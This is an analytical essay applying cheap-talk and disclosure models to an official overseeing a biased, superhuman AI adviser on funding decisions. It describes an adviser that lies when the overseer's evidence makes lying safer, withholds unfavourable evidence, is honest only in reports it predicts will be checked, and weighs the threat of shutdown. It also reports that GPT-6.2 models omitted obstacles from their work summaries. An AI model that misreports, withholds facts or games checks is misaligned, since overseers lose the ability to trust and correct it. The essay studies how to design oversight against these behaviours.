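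Ivanov suggests weapons procurement as an application. The US military, which he takes to favour costlier weapons than Congress does, would test a weapon at successively lower temperatures set by Congress and report after each test.

These schemes also change how a wider knowledge gap affects the official's error. Over a range of width *L*, a perfectly informed adviser leaves a residual variance of about *bL*/3, which grows with the gap. A suitably coarsened adviser leaves about *b*²/3, whatever the range. Staged testing leaves 4*b*³/(3*L*), which falls as the range widens because the imprecise region below 4*b* takes up a smaller share of it. At a bias of 0.01 and a range of 1, the typical errors are 0.057, 0.006 and 0.001 of the fund. With a perfectly informed adviser, the error grows because the adviser can tell neighbouring states apart, so it stops growing if somebody can remove that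 ability.

Both schemes assume that the official controls the tests, but Frug shows that the official may not have to. A patient is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and should spend 0, 1 or 2 on treatment accordingly. The doctor wants a sick patient to spend 1 more than he should. If the doctor knows the diagnosis from the start, the patient can learn only whether he is ill. Suppose instead that she has two tests, one for each degree of illness, that each take a day, and that she secretly chooses which to run. Then there is an equilibrium in which the patient learns his exact diagnosis. The doctor tests for the severe illness on the first day, because only a report that day can get the patient to spend 2, and for the mild illness on the second.

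The patient can believe a first-day report because he knows that the doctor cannot have run both tests by then. An AI adviser might be able to finish both tests before the first report was due, and it would then be in the position of the doctor who knew the diagnosis from the start.

### Advisers who choose what to learn

An adviser may choose on its own to stay partly ignorant. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies an adviser that pays for its information and chooses, unobserved, how finely to investigate. In every equilibrium where the adviser doesn't randomise over what to learn, it reports everything it finds. If it were going to send the same report after two different findings, it could save the cost of telling them apart and send that report anyway.

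In Pei's uniform-quadratic case, the official still learns no more than she would from a perfectly informed adviser. The adviser does not gather the information that a perfectly informed one would withhold. With a cost parameter *c*, neighbouring intervals differ in length by 4*b*/(1 − 12*c*). Whenever there is an informative equilibrium, that difference is at least as large in size as the 4*b* for a perfectly informed adviser, so the reports are no more informative.

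Costs can, however, change which programmes the adviser is vaguer about. When *c* is high enough, the difference turns negative and the adviser is more precise about good programmes than about bad ones. At a bias of 0.1 and a *c* of 1/6, the highest at which it reports anything, the cut is at 0.70 instead of the perfectly informed adviser's 0.30. The adviser would still like to lower the cut so that "high" covered more programmes, but it is deterred because a more even split costs more to investigate under Pei's cost function.

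The argument holds only if the adviser starts with no private knowledge, has no other use for what it learns, and saves something by learning less. A model that has already read every trial record does not meet the first condition, and probably does not meet the other two.

Pei's model requires that the overseer cannot see what the adviser chose to investigate, whereas *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2018) requires that the decision-maker can. In the latter, the expert and the decision-maker have different but correlated ideal actions. Learning takes no effort, and the expert decides how precisely to learn about each action. If he makes the decision, he learns his own ideal action and takes it. If he only gives advice, he can do best by learning the decision-maker's ideal action exactly and getting only a noisy signal of his own. His recommendations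 are then unbiased, and she follows them exactly.

The expert stays partly ignorant of what would suit him so that the decision maker will believe him. This works only if she can see that he has done so. If his choice were hidden, he would learn his own ideal action, and his advice would lose much of its value. He may also have little reason to stay ignorant. In the paper's leading case, he is indifferent between this arrangement and some others that leave her worse off, and he strictly prefers it only where biased advice conveys less information. An official could log which files an AI model opens on the job, but the log would not include what the model learned in training.

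### An overseer with evidence of her own

So far the official has known only the range. In several models, giving her some evidence makes the adviser less careful.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives a small example in which the right share is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the bias is 1/3. With no evidence of her own, the official can learn whether the share is 0. She commits 0 if it is and 3/4 if it isn't, and her expected squared error is 1/24, or about 0.042.

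Now suppose the official commissions a study that gives the right answer 70% of the time and is otherwise off by one step. If the model knows that the share is 0, its target is 1/3. An honest report leads her to commit 0, which gives the model a squared loss of 0.111. If the model instead reports that the share is not 0, the study will probably show 0, and she will conclude that the truth is the lower of the two remaining values and commit 1/2. Otherwise she will commit 0.65. The model's expected loss from lying is only 0.050, so it lies, and its reports can no longer be informative. She is left with the study alone and an expected squared error of 0.071, which is higher than if she had not commissioned the study.

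The danger that a lie would push the decision too far kept the adviser honest. The overseer's own evidence makes lying safer by pulling her decision back towards the truth, which Moreno de Barreda calls the information effect. A risk effect works against it, because the adviser dislikes being unable to predict the overseer's decision exactly, and vaguer reports make that decision harder to predict. With squared losses, the information effect is stronger. For any bias, communication ends altogether if the overseer's evidence is precise enough. Ying Chen and Ernest Lai reached similar conclusions in related models, although in Lai's the overseer always gains more from her own information than she loses from the vaguer advice.

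The damage is usually smaller than in the three-state example. When the share can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the bias is 0.05, a study whose error has a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the official's expected squared error from 0.0159 to 0.0162. If the standard deviation is below about 0.17, the study makes her better off. The effect can also reverse if the adviser is extremely averse to risk.

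The principal can't easily promise not to look at her own evidence, because once the report has arrived, looking can only help. AI advice can also change how much evidence she gathers, even when the AI has no objective of its own. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much to investigate for herself, at a cost. In some decision problems, she investigates so much less that her decision is worse than it would have been without the advice.

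Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, reach the opposite conclusion from Moreno de Barreda by changing one assumption. Their overseer's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, and she cannot tell which. If the adviser's report fits her evidence, she gives the evidence more weight. If the report contradicts it, she concludes that her evidence was noise and follows the report alone. A lie is likely to contradict correct evidence and make her discard it, so the adviser again risks moving her decision further than it wants. The adviser can therefore credibly report more than it could to an overseer with no evidence. Even at a bias of 1/4, where it could tell such an overseer nothing, there is an equilibrium with two intervals. At large biases, the benefit shrinks again once her evidence is almost certain to be right.

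The disagreement depends on what an overseer does when her evidence conflicts with the adviser's report. If she compromises between the two, her evidence protects the adviser from the consequences of lying, but it doesn't if she disregards it. An official facing a superhuman model might well disregard her own evidence. That helps only if the model's report deserves the deference, as it does in equilibrium. If the model isn't playing its equilibrium strategy, an official who defers to it gives up her own evidence, which is her only defence.

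In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, Ishida and Shimizu find that an overseer who is as well informed as the adviser learns nothing from its reports, however small its bias. In their model, the two disagree only when both are uncertain about the state. A report changes the overseer's decision only when it conflicts with her own evidence, but that conflict makes both sides uncertain again, so they disagree.

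### Advisers that aim to please

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), better-informed people receive AI advice that is more informative and less tilted towards what they would like to believe. The tilt arises because the AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person perceives herself to be. A person who understands this can subtract the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less than she could because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts.

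Egorov and Sonin's model differs from Moreno de Barreda's in the adviser's objective. Moreno de Barreda's adviser wants a decision that is a fixed distance above the best one, whatever the overseer believes, while Egorov and Sonin's AI cares about the person's beliefs themselves. Someone with good evidence is presumably harder to please with a convenient story, so the AI gains less by sacrificing accuracy. The person's knowledge then reduces the bias as well as changing how she responds to it. An official who knew that her model had been trained on user approval would have more reason to study the trials herself than one whose model favoured spending for its own sake.

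The simpler model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) leaves out the loss of responsiveness. The AI shifts its message in the direction the user leans. Users who expect the right amount of shift correct for it on average, and only those who underestimate it are misled. Understanding the AI's incentive fully protects users in this model but only partly protects them in Egorov and Sonin's, where greater sophistication among users can make the communication itself worse.

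### Can anyone coarsen what a superhuman model knows?

Informational control looks like the best of these remedies for a moderate, known bias. To use it, the official would have to limit the model's information to which fifth of the range holds the right share. She could give it summary tables instead of patient records, or have a laboratory send it only a pass or a fail. But a capable model may infer from the summaries, and from everything else it has read, where in that fifth the share probably lies.

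The amount of leakage the scheme can tolerate depends on the number of intervals and the bias. With *N* equal intervals, neighbouring midpoints are 1/*N* apart, so the model reports honestly as long as its target is no more than 1/(2*N*) above the midpoint of the true interval. The bias accounts for *b* of that distance, so the model's private estimate can be up to 1/(2*N*) − *b* above the midpoint before the model gains by lying. The figures for a bias of 0.1 are as follows.

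| Equal intervals | Residual variance | Leakage tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.150 |
| Perfectly informed adviser | 0.0308 | not applicable |

The five-interval scheme, which gave the best result, fails if the adviser gets even the slightest hint that the share is in the upper part of its fifth. A three-interval scheme still works with a fair amount of leakage, and it leaves less than a third of the variance that remains with a perfectly informed adviser. The same margin also covers mistakes about the bias, since the three-interval scheme works for any bias up to 1/6 if nothing leaks. An official who was unsure of the bias or the leakage would do well to use fewer intervals than the formula gives.

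Ivanov shows that his staged tests with falling cutoffs still work if the adviser secretly knows whether the state is above or below some level. But the same knowledge can defeat an earlier scheme of his, which was meant to achieve full revelation by choosing each test based on previous reports. Both schemes would fail if a model could work out the state exactly before the first test.

Coarsening also discards more information than necessary if the bias turns out to be smaller than feared. An unbiased model would have told the official the exact share, but with three intervals she permanently gives up that precision. The information she withholds may also matter for other decisions, such as which patients should get the drug, where the model's objective might have matched hers. The more she relies on the model's superhuman grasp of the evidence, the more of that grasp she has to remove before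 she can believe its reports.

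## Can a strongly biased adviser still inform when several matters are at stake?

Once the bias reaches a quarter of the range, a single report on one programme gives the official no information. Coarsening the model's information doesn't help, but asking about a second programme can. Suppose she has separate funds for an asthma programme and an eczema programme, so money for one never comes out of the other. The right share of each fund to commit is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The model's objective is to maximise the total she commits, whatever the right shares are. If she asked about asthma alone, the only equilibrium would be babbling.

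Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that a strongly biased adviser can still credibly report which programme deserves more. If the amounts the two programmes deserve are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the official commits 2/3 to the programme the model ranks first and 1/3 to the other. The total is 1 under either ranking, so the model gains nothing by reversing it. The ranking reduces the official's residual variance on each programme from 1/12 to 1/18.

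This model has no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either. An adviser with the usual squared losses does have one. Let its bias be *b* on both programmes, and let the right shares be ω₁ for asthma and ω₂ for eczema. Ranking asthma first instead of eczema changes its total loss by

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}(\omega_1-\omega_2),$$

which is negative exactly when asthma deserves more. The bias has cancelled out. It makes a larger commitment more attractive on both programmes equally, and the ranking only decides which of them gets the larger one. All the argument needs from the adviser is that it should value a higher decision at least as much where the state is higher.

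If the adviser's bias is below about 0.19, she learns more from a separate two-interval report on each programme than from a ranking. Above that, she learns more from the ranking. Near 0.19, both leave a residual variance of about 1/18.

### Longer lists

With *N* programmes, the expected right share for the one ranked *j*th from the bottom is *j*/(*N* + 1). The variance that remains once the ranking is known averages 1/(6(*N* + 1)) per programme.

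| Programmes ranked | Residual variance per programme | Share of original variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.0556 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.0278 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.0152 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 2% |

Suppose a model wants each of fifty programmes to receive the whole of its fund. The principal still learns slightly more about each programme from the model's ranking of all fifty than from a single report by an adviser with a bias of 0.01. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when issues are independent and identically distributed, a complete ranking reveals essentially all of the adviser's information as the number of issues grows. Delegation doesn't improve similarly, because the model would commit the whole of every fund however many there were.

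A ranking reveals less when the values of the items depend on a common factor. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst ranking stocks that all rise and fall with the market. A long enough ranking reveals how each stock differs from the market but not whether the market will rise or fall. Similarly, if all the drugs on the official's list rested on the same mistaken theory, the ranking would look the same as if they all worked.

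### An adviser with a favourite

Now suppose the model's objective gives asthma money twice the weight of eczema money. Ranking asthma first scores 2 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 5/3, and ranking eczema first scores 4/3. The model would rank asthma first in every state, so the official would learn nothing from the ranking.

She can repair the report by changing what it means. On a square with the right share for asthma on the horizontal axis and the right share for eczema on the vertical axis, the plain ranking draws its dividing line along the diagonal. Chakraborty and Harbaugh rotate this line about the centre of the square, and at weights of 2 to 1 they derive a slope of √7 − 2, about 0.65. "Eczema" now means that the eczema share is above 0.18 plus 0.65 times the asthma share.

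| Report | Commitment to asthma | Commitment to eczema | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asthma" | 0.61 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| "Eczema" | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.50 |

Switching reports moves the eczema commitment twice as far as the asthma commitment, which exactly offsets the weights. The official learns less about asthma and more about eczema than she would from a plain ranking. Even if only asthma money counted, she could still learn from the model's report whether eczema deserved more or less than half its fund.

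Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) shows that some such line always exists when the adviser's preferences are *state-independent*, meaning that it ranks decisions the same way whatever the facts are. Any line through a point inside the square gives the model two possible reports, one for each side the truth could be on, and what the official would commit after each report determines the model's score. With the diagonal line, the model with the 2-to-1 weights scores higher by reporting "asthma". With a flat line, the report concerns eczema alone, and the model scores higher by reporting that eczema is good. The difference between the two scores changes smoothly as the line turns, so the scores are equal at some angle in between.

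The same reasoning covers any continuous objective and any distribution of states with no gaps. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps its two sides and reverses the sign of the difference, so the difference must be zero at some angle in between. This holds even for an adviser that wants one estimate high and the other low, such as a political campaign. In equilibrium, a campaign that praises its own candidate also improves voters' opinion of the opponent.

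If the objective is a weighted sum, the official can keep dividing each region in the same way, and in the limit she learns everything except one combination of the states. With equal weights, the model can report the exact difference between the two right shares. If the right share for asthma exceeds that for eczema by *d*, she commits (1 + *d*)/2 and (1 − *d*)/2, which again add up to 1. Her residual variance on each falls to 1/24, half its initial value. She still doesn't learn how much the two programmes deserve in total, because that is the one thing this model would always misreport.

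### What the adviser gains, and what the overseer gains

A model whose objective is total commitments has the same expected total whether or not the official listens. Under some other objectives, the adviser gains by being informative. Suppose the official will fund at most one programme, and will keep the money if that programme's expected merit is below that of some alternative. From the model's perspective, the alternative's merit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With no report, each programme has an expected merit of 1/2, so the model gets its grant half the time. If the model reports which programme is better, that programme's expected merit rises to 2/3, and so does the chance of a grant. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that an adviser gains from communication when it prefers extreme estimates to average ones, as here, and loses when it prefers average ones.

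In 2020 Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid worked out the most that an adviser with state-independent preferences can gain. The adviser can reach any payoff above what silence would bring, provided that some way of informing the overseer guarantees at least that payoff after every report. If some reports would bring more, the adviser can make them less precise until every report brings the same payoff, which leaves it no reason to lie. In the example the limit is 2/3, because the better programme's merit averages 2/3 and no set of reports can push every estimate of that merit above its average.

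The same rule guarantees the adviser much less when there is a single yes-or-no decision. Say the official approves a programme only if its expected merit is at least 0.6. Expected merit starts at 0.5, so any informative scheme includes a report after which she refuses, and an adviser that always wants a yes can't guarantee itself any approvals. Without a binding commitment, it would endorse every programme. If its developers bound the model to report "approve" exactly when merit was above 0.2, the programmes it endorsed would average 0.6 and she would approve them all, which would be 80% of all programmes.

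A long list can replace the commitment. In a 2007 example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a professor recommends students to an employer whose threshold is also 0.6. The professor wants every student hired but cares more about placing the better ones. The professor can get nearly 80% of a large class hired by naming a top group of fixed size without ranking the students in it. Adding a weak student to the group would mean dropping a stronger one.

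The official would be in the employer's position if her model named the top 80% of a long list. The report would be honest and remove 48% of her variance about merit, but it would be worth nothing to her, because the programmes she approved would average 0.6, which is only just good enough. With a complete ranking, she would approve 40% of them, averaging 0.8. Both reports are equilibria, but she and the model prefer different ones, so we can't expect the more informative one for the usual reason, which is that both sides prefer it.

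A single overseer who reasons correctly can't do worse than if she ignored the report, but several overseers can. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a defence lawyer addresses two jurors who must both vote to convict. One cares whether the defendant is guilty, the other whether he deserves punishment. If all the unknown quantities are uniformly distributed, the chance of conviction falls from 1/4 to 2/9 when the lawyer reveals which of the two points is weaker for the prosecution. Each juror's vote is better informed, but his expected payoff falls from 1/16 to 1/18 because the other juror now blocks more of the convictions he wanted.

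### What the overseer has to know

The tilted line works only if the official knows the weights. If she thinks they are equal when they are 2 to 1, the model always ranks asthma first, and she always commits 2/3 and 1/3. Her expected squared error on each programme is 1/9, worse than the 1/12 she would get by ignoring the model. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that informative equilibria survive some uncertainty about the adviser's objective, provided there are fewer possible objectives than issues.

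A ranking can also lose credibility when the person being advised has evidence of her own. For example, a professor who expects a strong candidate to interview well may be tempted to rank a weaker one first, since the strong one will get a job anyway. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that, in the settings they study, sorting a long enough list into two groups remains credible even when a complete ranking doesn't.

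### When one question bears on another

So far the two programmes have been unrelated. Now suppose the asthma and eczema drugs act on the same immune pathway, so that each extra 0.10 of merit in the eczema programme raises the best estimate for asthma by 0.05. The model has studied only the eczema drug. Its objective matches the official's exactly on eczema but has a bias of *b* on asthma.

If the programmes were unrelated, the model would report the eczema share exactly. But here a higher eczema figure also brings in asthma money. Exaggerating by *x* adds *x*² to the model's eczema loss and changes its asthma loss from *b*² to (*b* − *x*/2)², leaving aside uncertainty it can't affect. The total is smallest when *x* is 0.4*b*, so the model behaves like an adviser with a bias of 0.4*b* on eczema. Once *b* reaches 5/8, it can tell her nothing about the eczema programme, even though the two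 of them agree completely on it.

Levy and Razin's *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007) shows how links of this kind limit communication as the conflict grows, even when the adviser knows the state on both dimensions. A sufficiently biased adviser will not give up anything in the direction of the conflict to gain accuracy elsewhere. Such an adviser will use two different reports only if both leave the overseer with the same expectation in that direction. If good news on the agreed question is always good news on the disputed one, no two reports can do this. Levy and Razin's supplement extends the result to preferences much like Crawford and Sobel's, where the probability of the overseer's most likely decision approaches one as the bias grows. More complicated links allow a few decisions, up to a fixed number.

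*Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an earlier draft by Levy and Razin, goes further and argues that when conflicts are large, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence. This is compatible with the guarantee that a dividing line always exists, because that guarantee applies to advisers whose preferences don't depend on the state. An adviser with squared losses still cares a little about the truth, so the states in which it is indifferent have to fall exactly along the dividing line, which is hard to arrange when the issues differ. For two independent issues and a bias of 1/2, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find an informative equilibrium for weights up to 3 to 1. At a bias of 1 the limit falls to 5 to 3, so they find none for the 2-to-1 adviser.

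That failure may matter less than it seems. For an adviser whose loss depends on plain distance, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the gain from misreporting under the tilted-line scheme approaches zero as the biases grow in proportion to one another. Even a slight penalty for lying would presumably then outweigh it. The plain ranking also remains credible under perfect symmetry, however closely the issues are related.

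Adding independent issues also helps, because some pair will probably be similar enough to compare. With a bias of 1 on every issue and weights that differ by no more than a factor of ten, six issues are enough. Adding an issue can help even when the adviser is extremely biased on it. If the model's bias on eczema is 1/4, a report on eczema alone cannot inform the official. If asthma is added, with a bias of 1, there is an equilibrium in which she commits either 0.11 to eczema and 0.54 to asthma, or 0.61 to eczema and 0.49 to asthma. Asthma money matters so much to the model's objective that a small change in it offsets a large change in eczema money.

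### How much agreement does an informative report need?

*When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2024) drops the assumption that both sides want higher decisions in higher states. With only two possible decisions, an informative equilibrium requires at least one state in which both sides want a yes and at least one in which both want a no. If they also agree in every other state, such an equilibrium always exists. If they disagree in some, its existence depends on how much is at stake in those states.

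With three decisions, the adviser and overseer no longer have to agree on rankings for a report to be informative. In one of Kamada and Siththaranjan's examples, the two sides rank the decisions in opposite order in every state, yet the adviser's report helps both. The middle decision is a compromise worth 1 to each side in one state, 2 in another and 3 in the last, while a coin toss between the extremes is always worth 2 to each. Both sides therefore agree on when the compromise is better than the coin toss, and the report conveys this. The example needs three states, because with only two states and opposite rankings, the overseer never gains from any equilibrium.

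In the two-decision case, whenever an informative equilibrium exists, there is one in which the adviser gets the decision it prefers in every state. The official may still be better off in that equilibrium than without the report.

### Recommendations the overseer can't improve on

*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) finds the same pattern when the overseer can choose from a range of actions. Suppose the official sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug. She wants patients at exactly the ideal pressure, while the model's objective is best met at *b* above it. Higher doses lower pressure on average, but irregularly, so a slightly higher dose can turn out worse. The model knows the effect of every dose, but the official knows only the average trend, the size of the irregularities and the pressure without treatment.

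The model recommends the smallest dose that leaves patients *b* above the ideal. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, she would subtract the bias and the report would unravel. Here she knows exactly what the recommended dose does and how far it is from what she wants, but not which dose would be better. Lower doses are all worse for her, or the model would have recommended one of them. Raising the dose by δ changes her expected loss from *b*² to

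$$(b-|\mu|\delta)^2+\sigma^2\delta,$$

where |μ| is the average fall in pressure per unit of dose and σ² is the variance each unit adds. If *b* is at most σ²/(2|μ|), every increase makes her expected loss larger, so she follows the recommendation.

If |μ| is 1, σ² is 0.4, and untreated pressure is 0.5 above the ideal, she would choose a dose of 0.3 on her own and expect a loss of 0.16. A model with a bias of 0.15 reduces her loss to 0.0225 and gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen with full authority. With no upper limit on the dose, some dose would almost certainly bring patients to the ideal pressure. The model knows which dose that is, but she never learns it.

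Aybas and Callander show that an upper limit on the dose can make larger biases workable, as long as the model's preferred outcome for patients is still better than no treatment. If no permitted dose brings the outcome as low as *b*, the model recommends the one that comes closest, which is also the best permitted dose for the official. Because she can't rule out that the recommended dose is already the best one, taking a higher dose looks riskier. The limit has to be tight enough for that risk to outweigh the possible benefit.

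They distinguish an adviser's *influence* (how finely its advice reflects what it knows) from its *power* (how far outcomes favour it). In Crawford and Sobel's model, the overseer keeps the power, and the adviser has to be vague to be believed. In the dosing example, the AI adviser has both influence and power. A superhuman adviser seems more likely than a human one to have both, because the less the official understands how the options relate to one another, the less she can do with a recommendation except follow it.

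It also changes who bears the loss from the disagreement. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, the model's expected loss is *b*² larger than the principal's. When there is no upper limit on the dose, the outcome of following the recommendation is certain, so the principal loses nothing to uncertainty. She loses *b*² from the disagreement, and the model loses nothing.

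## What can an overseer recover by checking part of a report?

So far the official has had no way to check the model's reports. Suppose now that the model can attach trial records that nobody can forge, so it can withhold evidence but not misreport it. The right share is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the model's objective favours the largest commitment it can get. With cheap talk, the official would learn nothing from such a model, because with these three values babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is above 3/8.

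### Why withholding unravels

Suppose the official expects the model to withhold the records in every state. After silence she commits 1/2, the average. If the right share is 1, the model gains by showing the records, since she then commits 1. Once she understands this, she infers from silence that the right share is 0 or 1/2, so she commits 1/4. Now the model also gains by showing records that support 1/2. It then stays silent only when the right share is 0, so she always learns the right share exactly.

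Economists call this *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples who may be vague but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters.

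The argument works for a bias of any size. If several states share one vague report, the official commits their average, which is below the highest of them. In that highest state, the model's target is above the state, so showing the records moves her decision closer to the target. The model therefore always shows the records in the highest state of any such group, whether *b* is 0.01 or 100. The official needs to know only the direction of the bias. If she could not tell whether the model favoured or opposed the programme, she would not know which state to assume when it withheld something.

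Disclosure costs can prevent full disclosure. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith considers a firm that pays a fixed cost *c* to disclose its value. If that value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the firm discloses only values above 2*c*. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium if the cost never exceeds the value disclosed. For a model that only has to attach a file, the cost is probably negligible.

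Milgrom also considers a buyer who, like the official with her limited time, can take in only *k* items of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose the right share is the average of ten trial results, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the official has time for two. A model that always favours more money shows her the best two, which leaves 55% of her original variance about the right share. Two results picked at random would leave 80%. She learns more from the biased selection because she can also infer that none of the eight unseen results is higher than the lower of the two shown. To make that inference, she has to know that there were ten results and how the model chose. If she took the best two as typical, she would commit 0.86 on average, although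 the right share averages 0.50.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom points out that his main result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firms. One of his answers, which Smith's lecture sets out, is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that.

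In the example with three possible shares, suppose there is a 3/4 chance that the model has evidence. If it always showed its evidence, silence would mean that it had none, and the official would commit 1/2. A model with evidence that the programme deserves nothing would then do better to stay silent. The official expects this, so after silence she allows for both possibilities, that the model has no evidence and that it is hiding bad evidence, and commits 1/4. That is still more than the 0 she would commit if she saw the bad evidence, so the model withholds it. The model shows evidence that supports 1/2 or 1.

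| Chance that the model has evidence | Commitment after silence | Variance left if it withholds bad news | Variance left if it shows all it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 69% | 50% |

The size of the bias now matters, but only up to a point. In the 75% case, a model with a bias below 1/8 has a target so close to 0 that it does better to show bad results. With any bias above 1/4 it withholds them, and a still larger bias makes the official no worse off. The size of the bias has a much milder effect here than in cheap talk.

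If the right share can be anywhere from 0 to 1, an adviser with the same 3/4 chance of having evidence will hide any evidence that the share is below 1/3. Smith suggests that this kind of disclosure model suits drug companies, because investors don't know when trial results arrive. He also cites evidence that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

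The official can benefit when the model knows much more than she does. If everyone knows that the model has read every trial record, she can treat its silence about a result as bad news. This inference is less safe when nobody knows whether evidence exists, for example about how the drug interacts with another still in development.

Current models sometimes leave out unwelcome facts. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A summary can omit such an obstacle without containing a false sentence.

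Readers will often miss an omitted obstacle, because a report that mentions no obstacle usually comes from a task that had none. Suppose obstacles block one task in ten, and a model mentions half of them. Then one in nineteen of the reports that mention no obstacle omits one. Under unravelling, the reader would distrust every such report, but one in nineteen is too few to make her do that.

OpenAI's tests do not show that the models had anything to gain from the omissions, so a bias may not be the cause. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. An overseer can also require the model to list every obstacle or state that there were none. If the model then leaves one out, its report contains a false statement that she can check against the log of the work.

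### Checking one part of a claim

Often the official could check any part of a report but has time for only one. Suppose she judges the drug programme by two scores, effectiveness and safety, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. She wants to approve the programme if the scores add up to at least 1. The model has access to both scores, and its objective is to get the programme approved whatever they are.

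Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) show in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* that the overseer does best by letting the model choose which score she checks and approving when that score is at least 2/3. She is then wrong 1/6 of the time. She would be wrong 1/4 of the time if she always checked effectiveness and approved when it was at least 1/2, and half the time if she checked nothing.

No rule does better, even one that chooses checks at random. Suppose a programme that scores 0.6 for both effectiveness and safety deserves approval, but one that scores 0.6 on either and 0.3 on the other does not. The model can describe either of the two bad programmes as the good one. Whichever score the overseer checks, one of the bad programmes matches the description on that score. If she rejects the description to be safe, she also rejects the good programme. Under any rule, therefore, her chances of error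 on the three programmes add up to at least 1.

Random checks help in some other cases. Suppose a programme has three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval if at least two are good. The official does best by asking the model to name two good aspects and checking one of them at random. She is wrong in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 under the best predictable rule.

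*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that a single random check can reveal everything if the adviser's payoff rises in proportion to the overseer's estimate, instead of depending on a yes or a no. Suppose the right share is the average of the two scores, and the programme scores 0.6 for effectiveness and 0.2 for safety. The official asks the model to choose the odds of each check and expects it to choose them in proportion to the scores, which here means a 3/4 chance of checking effectiveness and a 1/4 chance of checking safety. She then divides the score she finds by the probability of having checked it. Either check gives her 0.8, the sum of the two scores, so she commits half of that, 0.4.

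If the model requests even odds instead, her estimate of the total is 1.2 when she checks effectiveness and 0.4 when she checks safety, so the average is still 0.8. No choice of odds can raise her average estimate, so a model whose objective is to maximise the money given gains nothing by lying. A model with the usual squared losses does strictly worse by lying, however large its upward bias, because a lie makes her decision less predictable without raising its average.

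The scheme depends on how the two qualities combine. A drug that works but is too dangerous to use is worth nothing, so the right share may be closer to the lower of the two scores than to their average. The official would then have to check effectiveness every time to stop the model from presenting a safe but useless drug as perfect, and also check safety every time to stop it from doing the same with an effective but dangerous one. Carroll and Egorov prove that no rule with one check achieves full learning when qualities are complements in this way. A long chain of reasoning is an extreme case, because if one false step in a hundred ruins the conclusion, a single random check has a one in a hundred chance of finding it.

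### How likely must exposure be?

A small chance of exposure can still deter lies if exposure costs the model enough. Let *G* be what the model gains from a successful lie, compared with an honest report. Let *p* be the probability that a check exposes the lie. Let *D* be the penalty, measured as the difference for the model between a lie that succeeds and one that fails. The model expects to gain *G* and lose *pD* by lying, so it has no reason to lie if

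$$pD \ge G.$$

Suppose the right share is 1/2, the model favours as much money as possible, and the official commits nothing if she exposes a lie. A successful lie gets the whole fund instead of half, so *G* is 1/2. The penalty *D* is 1, so she has to expose half of all lies. If the right share is only 0.1, she has to expose nine in ten, because the model would get little money by telling the truth and so has little to lose by lying. If the right share is 1/2 but exposure also loses the model commitments to other programmes worth nine times the fund, *D* is 10 and she needs to expose only one lie in twenty.

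The probability *p* is the chance that the official checks a report multiplied by the chance that the check catches a lie. If the adviser is superhuman, a check may very rarely catch a lie. The official can have a laboratory repeat an assay, but she may be unable to judge whether the model had good reason to discount one trial and rely on another. A second model could help her by searching for errors, as in proposals for debate between models. If her checks also flag honest reports, the model risks a penalty either way, so only the difference between the rates at which she flags lies and honest reports deters lying.

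It is also unclear what would penalize an AI system. A fine has no effect on a model whose objective does not include money. Losing the official's trust matters only if the objective extends beyond the present report. Developers could train a model against false reports, which would give it a lying cost if the training worked as intended. They could also threaten to shut it down or replace it, but the threat would work only if shutdown or replacement would hinder the model's objective. A model that could predict which reports the official would check could be honest only in those.

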